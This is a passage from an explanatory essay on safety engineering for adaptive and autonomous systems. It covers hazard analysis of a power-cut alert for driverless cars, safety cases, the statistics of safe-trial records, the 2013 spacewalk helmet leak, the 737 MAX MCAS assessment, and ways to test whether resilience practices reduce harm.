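| I | Chooses among options that are safe in all conditions | Picks one of several tested waiting times |
| II | Chooses among options that are safe only in certain conditions, after checking those conditions | Stops requesting confirmation when an alert reports a power cut |
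| III | Uses options that nobody could show to be safe in advance, and assesses them during operation | Works out a new crossing order with other cars |

The power-cut alert shows why the analysis is worth doing. On an ordinary evening, a car that can't see a lit lamp asks for help, because low sun may be hiding a red light. With the alert on, it assumes the lamp is dead. If the alert is still on after the power returns, the car may cross on red. An alert that names the wrong district has the same effect, and one that arrives late leaves the helpers with the backlog it was meant to prevent. An engineer could add two requirements: the alert shall lapse after ten minutes unless the power company renews it, and the car shall still ask for help if cross traffic is moving as if it had a green light.

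Diemert and Weber tried their method on three published designs. They found eight unsafe control actions for a water heater, 29 for a network of wireless security sensors and 45 for UNDERSEA, an underwater vehicle design. They proposed 15, 48 and 50 remedies respectively, written as "shall" statements. In one UNDERSEA scenario, a sensor slows down and the part of the system that adapts detects this. But its model of how the vehicle's speed affects accuracy is wrong, so it chooses too high a speed and the vehicle records bad measurements.

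These counts show that an analyst can apply the method, but not that it finds more than ordinary STPA would. Diemert and Weber did all three analyses themselves, wrote only one or two scenarios for each unsafe action, and left a comparison with ordinary STPA to later work. Their basic point doesn't depend on the counts, as the power-cut alert illustrates.

### Arguing that it is safe enough

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. McDermid and colleagues describe an eight-phase method for building a safety case for an autonomous system. Engineers first define the operating context and the hazardous scenarios, then write a "safe operating concept", a general account of how the system will stay safe. This account might include giving way to emergency services. A habit discovered in an interview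 could enter the case at this stage, before it becomes a detailed requirement. Later phases deal with the design, failures, operation outside the intended context and testing.

An argument for the invented taxi service might look like this:

```
Claim: the service copes with dark traffic lights
       (context: this city, these streets, up to 100 cars)
|-- 1. One car gets through one dark junction
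|      Evidence: staged trials of the creeping rule
|-- 2. Many dark junctions do not swamp the helpers
|      Evidence: a drill in which every car sends requests
|-- 3. A car that cannot get through stops clear of the junction
|      Evidence: trials without a connection to the helpers
|-- 4. The power-cut alert adds no unacceptable risk
       Evidence: STPA of the alert, and tests of its requirements
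```

Without the second claim, a company could present excellent evidence about single junctions and still leave 92 cars in the street. Koopman similarly argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require a company that mishandles a power cut to prove that it can handle an earthquake. The drill would not be enough proof, because an earthquake may also bring down the phone network. No request would then reach a helper, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on whether the third claim is true.

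A safety case also goes out of date. In *Towards a Resilience Assurance Model for Robotic Autonomous Systems*, Campean, Kabir and colleagues (2021) argue that design-stage evidence is not enough for a system that adapts, because it relies on fixed assumptions about behaviour that keeps changing. For instance, sensors wear, and a car with a scratched lens may no longer distinguish an unlit lamp from a dim one. Campean and colleagues propose updating the safety case while the system is in service, but have so far offered only a concept.

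Trapp suggests using today's cars to gather missing evidence for the next release. The new software runs in "shadow mode", where it makes and records decisions but does not control the car. This would work well for checking whether a car can recognise dark lights, but poorly for testing creeping forward, because other drivers can't react to a movement the car doesn't make.

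## How can real resilience be told apart from luck?

Trials in which a driverless car creeps across dark junctions without trouble would support the claim that creeping works, but a run of luck would produce the same record. Suppose a driver goes straight through every dark junction without slowing, and one crossing in 500 ends in a crash. She has an 82% chance of getting through 100 of them unharmed, and a researcher who counted what went right would then find 100 successes.

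An observer can learn very little about how someone drives from the outcome of a single crossing. If a careful driver crashes once in 50,000 crossings and a careless driver once in 500, their chances of crossing safely are 99.998% and 99.8%. The observer would learn far more by watching whether the driver slows down and looks.

### Overconfidence and hindsight

Leveson thinks success can also make an operation more dangerous. When no losses occur, people conclude that the risk has fallen, although it hasn't. They then become less cautious, and the risk rises. She attributes most major accidents to this kind of overconfidence, but supports "most" only by citing her own earlier work. Ale, Hartford and Slater (2019), in *Variability*, give an example of how it starts. Somebody postpones painting a white storage tank because a little rust seems harmless, and some years later the tank is brown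 with rust and everyone is used to it.

Holbrook and colleagues want to study success, but they similarly warn that people in a very safe system can take risks and still finish the job, because they have many chances to notice and correct the problem. A sound decision can also end badly. Investigators often judge whether an action was good only after they know the outcome. The NASA team therefore wants to separate behaviour that supports resilience from behaviour that merely comes before a good outcome.

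That is the right aim, but they describe the first group as "universally desired", and few actions are. The captain who slows early keeps her distance from the aircraft in front but may leave less room for the one behind. As a practical safeguard, reviewers could watch a recording up to the moment of decision and judge the decision before learning what happened next.

Leveson's objection is strongest against learning only from success, which Holbrook and colleagues don't propose. Their first recommendation is to define safety by both the presence of desired behaviour and the absence of undesired behaviour.

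### Water in a helmet

On 9 July 2013 the European astronaut Luca Parmitano returned to the International Space Station after a spacewalk of just over six hours. When his helmet came off, it contained between half a litre and a litre of water. His partner, Christopher Cassidy, had seen no water when they were face to face at the hatch, so the crew reasoned that the water had entered the helmet while the airlock was filling with air. Parmitano had been leaning forward then, and could have squeezed his drink bag with his chest and opened its valve with his chin.

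The controllers on the ground accepted this explanation and told him to use a new bag. Nobody mentioned the water at either briefing before the next spacewalk, a week later. According to the investigating board's report, NASA's *International Space Station (ISS) EVA Suit Water Intrusion* (2013), the water came from the suit itself, not the bag. Debris had blocked small holes in the device that separates water from the suit's circulating oxygen, so water was spilling into the oxygen flowing to the helmet.

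The board's timeline of the second spacewalk, counted from Parmitano's first report of water, runs like this:

| Minutes | Event |
|---|---|
| −6 | His carbon dioxide sensor stops giving a valid reading. |
| 0 | He reports a lot of water at the back of his head and doubts that it comes from the bag. |
| 3 | A controller suggests to a colleague that it may come from the ventilation port. |
| 5 | Parmitano guesses that it came from the bag after all. |
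| 10 | He says that the leak is not from the bag and is increasing. |
| 11 | He drinks what is left in the bag. |
| 13 | The flight director and a controller discuss the empty bag as the likely source. |
| 16 | Parmitano again doubts that it is the bag. The crew and controllers consider sweat, urine and the cooling garment. |
| 24 | Mission control ends the spacewalk. |
| 45 | The airlock hatch closes. |
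| 57 | His helmet comes off. |

On the way back, the water spread over Parmitano's eyes, nose and ears. He could hardly see, his radio kept cutting out, and he felt his way along the cable of his safety tether. His helmet had taken in 1 to 1.5 litres. CBS News' *NASA vows to correct problems that led to dangerous EVA leak* calls the leak the most serious known incident during a NASA spacewalk. The board thought that Parmitano's calm may have saved his life.

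It also found that the controllers had performed well given what they knew, and traced much of the trouble to their beliefs. Small amounts of water had turned up in helmets before without serious harm, so staff treated them as normal. They expected a larger amount to cling to the inside of the helmet, or to stall the suit's fan as water had done on Earth. Several also feared that a formal report on the first leak would start a long investigation and disrupt preparations for the next spacewalk.

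The first spacewalk was a success if judged by its outcome. Something unexpected happened, the crew found a plausible explanation, and the team quickly adjusted. A researcher who interviewed them that week might well have recorded "recognises a leaking drink bag and replaces it" as a resilience mechanism.

A second improvisation had a similar flaw. Controllers sent up a procedure for drying the suit afterwards with a vacuum cleaner. They had checked that the vacuum cleaner fitted a non-working suit but had not tried the procedure on a working one. The suction drew oxygen from the suit's emergency tank, creating a possible fire hazard around an electrical appliance. No fire started, so this too would have looked like a successful adaptation if nobody had noticed the drop in pressure.

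The case doesn't favour either school of safety. NASA's board recommended updating the suit's failure mode and effects analysis and adding asphyxiation to its hazard reports, which is work for a failure-focused analyst. But the first leak was also the kind of warning that Hollnagel's "monitoring" is supposed to catch, and staff had a reason not to pursue it.

The usual way of explaining such events is with fault trees, root-cause analysis and similar methods. Holbrook and colleagues cite an earlier NASA assessment, which concluded that reliance on these methods had contributed to people missing cues before mishaps. This is part of their case for studying what people do when work succeeds. Holbrook, Nemeth and colleagues later studied the space station's managers and staff in *Best Practices for Organizational Resilience in the International Space Station (ISS) Program* (2025).

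In March 2022 a crew found a thin film of water, 8 to 10 inches across, in a helmet after another spacewalk. This time NASA investigated, according to *ISS EVA80 EMU Water in the Helmet Failure and Associated Analytical Response*. The most likely cause, unlike last time, was that the suit's cooling unit had let some water through under a heavy load of moisture. One case can't show that staff now pursue every small leak, but it is better evidence of learning than nine years without a drowning would be, because it shows how people responded to a warning.

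### What a run of safe trials can prove

Suppose a car has crossed 1,000 dark junctions without a collision. If the chance of a collision is p each time, and the crossings are independent, the chance of 1,000 safe crossings is (1 − p)<sup>1,000</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. For n safe trials:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

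The 3 in the 3/n bound comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 safe crossings, the bound is about 0.3%, or one collision in 333 crossings. The true rate may be far lower, but with 95% confidence the record rules out only rates above that bound. A single collision in the 1,000 crossings would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.47%.

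Very safe operations need enormous samples:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials needed without a loss |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 collision in 1,000 crossings | 3,000 crossings |
| Fewer than 1 death in 100 million miles | 300 million miles |
| Fewer fatal accidents than airliners had in 2007–2016 (62 in 245.4 million departures) | About 12 million flights |

If none of Waymo's 7,000-odd crossings during the San Francisco power cut had ended in a collision, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about one collision in 2,300 crossings. But the cars ran the same software in the same city on the same day. If the danger lies in heavy rain, 7,000 crossings on a dry evening provide almost no evidence about it.

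Someone must also choose the starting point of the count beforehand, because a company that starts counting the day after its last collision will always have a clean record. If engineers change the software that decides when to cross, they must restart the count unless they have a reason to believe that the old crossings still apply.

Testers can learn faster by measuring something that varies on every trial, such as how close a car comes to pedestrians. A car that misses pedestrians by three metres on most crossings and by 20 centimetres on a few has a problem, even if it hits no one. This distance is useful only if smaller distances are associated with more collisions, which testers would have to establish separately.

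### Too much credit for recovery

Engineers who value human recovery can rely on it too heavily. Ale and colleagues warn that believing people will cope with the unexpected weakens prevention efforts. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case.

The aircraft had new software, MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, so a false reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly when nothing was wrong. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed this way in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in all.

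Boeing had considered unwanted activation and rated the hazard in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", according to a September 2019 report on the safety assessment by the US National Transportation Safety Board. The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it with the controls and procedures they already had. The rating mattered because designers must show that no single failure can cause a "catastrophic" condition, but need not show this for a "major" one.

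Boeing tested the assumption by observing how pilots in a simulator responded when the tail surface moved as MCAS would move it. The test did not reproduce the false sensor reading that might cause the movement. A false reading can also set off a stall warning that shakes the control column, along with alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots in the simulator therefore had one problem to recognise, while a crew in service could face several warnings that seemed to point to different faults.

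An earlier simulator session suggested that recovery could come too late. The US House transportation committee's final report, published in 2020, says that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed a response time of about four seconds.

The day before Flight 610, another crew recovered from the same fault in the same aircraft. They used the cut-out switches to turn off the motor that moves the tail surface, and landed at their destination. A third pilot was on the flight deck. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report, the crew's written defect report left out the stall warning and the use of the switches. As with the first spacewalk, the flight ended safely, but the next crew faced the same hazard.

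That flight and the two crashes are too few to show whether pilots can handle the fault. With one recovery in three known flights, a standard 95% interval for the recovery rate runs from about 1% to 91%. By the rule of three, an engineer who wanted to show that at least 99% of crews would respond in time would have to test about 300 ordinary airline crews, with every warning that the real fault would produce, and all of them would have to succeed. It is often cheaper than running such a trial to use a second sensor and limit how far the software can move the tail, so that safety depends less on the crew. Boeing made both changes before the aircraft returned to service.

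A driverless service can make the same mistake with its remote staff. A drill that measures their response times should include the calls, alarms and confusing images they would face in a real power cut.

### Do Safety-II programmes reduce harm?

Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, says that accident figures from organisations that have adopted Safety-II and related approaches have not settled whether the approaches work. He groups Safety-II with "Safety Differently" and "Human and Organizational Performance" and calls them the "New View". He writes that no published, peer-reviewed study had shown whether any of their propositions was valid, although regulators in Australia, Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand had taken them up.

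Cooper also complains that the central terms are vague. He cites a 2015 review of resilience engineering by Righi and colleagues, who thought the lack of well-defined concepts was holding back field research. For example, if one hospital counts any departure from a procedure as resilience and another counts only departures that prevented harm, nobody can combine their results. Cooper also cites Pillay for the finding that a decade of resilience work had not reduced injuries.

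Some of Cooper's other criticisms are weaker. He says the New View has no new practical methods for improving safety, yet in the same paper he describes FRAM, which is a method even though it may not have been shown to reduce injuries. He also relies on a description of resilience engineering as working as close as possible to the boundary of failure. That hardly fits the captain who slows early, or the tower controllers who told the NASA team they add safety buffers. Cooper works at a safety consultancy, BSMS, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, as do consultants who sell the New View.

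The evidence for established safety work is also thin, as Provan and colleagues noted, but this doesn't show that Safety-II works any better. Cooper's survey of the evidence is six years old, though Coville and colleagues still reported little immediate benefit in 2024. Safety-II's effect on harm remains unproven, but that isn't evidence that it has no effect.

A before-and-after comparison would not prove that a Safety-II programme reduces injuries. Suppose a company runs 20 depots, each with an expected ten injuries a year. By chance alone, the five worst depots in any year will average about 14. If managers start the programme in those five, injuries will probably fall to about ten per depot the following year, even if the programme does nothing. A fairer trial would start the programme now in ten depots chosen at random and a year later in the other ten.

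Reporting can distort the comparison in the other direction. A programme that persuades staff to talk about their work may increase the number of recorded minor injuries, because people stop hiding them. Before the trial begins, managers should choose a measure that is hard to hide, such as injuries that need hospital treatment. Such injuries are rarer, so the trial will need more depots or more time.

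### Taking the mechanism away

A single mechanism is easier to test than a whole philosophy. The most direct test is to remove the mechanism and see what gets worse, which a simulator allows without putting anyone at risk. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety During an In-Flight Airspeed Failure* (Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, 2017) addresses the related problem of measuring what pilots contribute when an instrument fails.

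For the creeping rule, a tester could run 200 simulated arrivals at a dark junction with the rule switched on, then the same kinds of arrival with it switched off. With invented results:

| Creeping rule | Cleared the junction within 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| On | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Off | 150 of 200 (75%) |

The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 13 to 27, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the result depends on how the simulated drivers behave. If a programmer wrote them to give way whenever another car creeps forward, the result reflects the programmer's assumption about drivers. Having real people control the other cars would make the test slower but much more convincing.

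People also compensate when something is missing. If a tester blocks one pilot's view of the other's hands, the crew may talk more, and performance may hardly change. The tester should also measure workload and try a harder problem that leaves no time for talking. Otherwise she might conclude that the view was worthless when the crew was working harder to replace it.

### Matched events

Simulators can't reproduce everything, so researchers also need real events. Ale and colleagues describe the difficulty of interpreting these events as the denominator problem. Investigators may find a certain deviation in many accidents, but they need to know whether it is more common where accidents happen than where they don't. When a carmaker recalls a model because a defect caused one crash, tens of thousands of cars usually turn out to have the same defect and no crash. By the same reasoning, a helpful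 action should be less common where things went badly than where they went well.

Suppose a researcher finds 50 approaches on which the gap to the aircraft ahead fell below the legal minimum. For each, she picks four approaches to the same runway with similar weather, traffic and spacing at 20 miles out, on which the gap held. The invented counts are:

| | Crew slowed early | Crew did not | Total |
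|---|---|---|---|
| Gap was lost | 10 (20%) | 40 | 50 |
| Gap held | 120 (60%) | 80 | 200 |

From the first row alone, she could tell only that a fifth of the crews who lost the gap had slowed early, and she might even blame the slowing. The second row shows that early slowing was three times as common among crews who kept the gap.

She has to match the flights on conditions before the crew acted. If she matched them on spacing at five miles out, early slowing would already have changed that spacing, and most of its benefit would not show up in the table. Matching can't remove every difference. Crews who slow early may also be more experienced, and their experience may help in other ways.

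This design is stronger than the comparison of five dual-engine failures, which differed in too many ways. But rare emergencies may not have close matches.

### Predictions made in advance

Anyone who knows how an event ended can usually find an action that seems to explain it. A researcher who tests 20 strategies that do nothing, using the usual 5% significance threshold, has a 64% chance of finding at least one that appears to work. She can guard against this by writing down, before she sees the results, which mechanism should help, by how much and under what conditions.

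If creeping works because drivers watch one another, it should shorten standoffs when they have a clear view and do little when a parked bus blocks their view. If it helps equally in both cases, creeping may still be useful, but the explanation is wrong, and an engineer who relies on that explanation may build the wrong thing.

The NASA team's explanation for the timing of control checks at Barcelona is that crews wait for a turn from which they can see the runway queue. This kind of test could be applied to it at an airport where the queue comes into view on a straight stretch. If the explanation is right, the checks will cluster on that stretch. If crews simply have a habit of checking at turns, they will wait for the next turn.

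The drink-bag explanation was also testable. If squeezing the bag had released the water, a full bag should leak under pressure. The day after the second spacewalk, the crew inspected the bag for damage, filled it and pressed on it, and it didn't leak. Nobody had asked for that test in the week between the two spacewalks, so the first real test of the explanation came when Parmitano went outside with a new bag.
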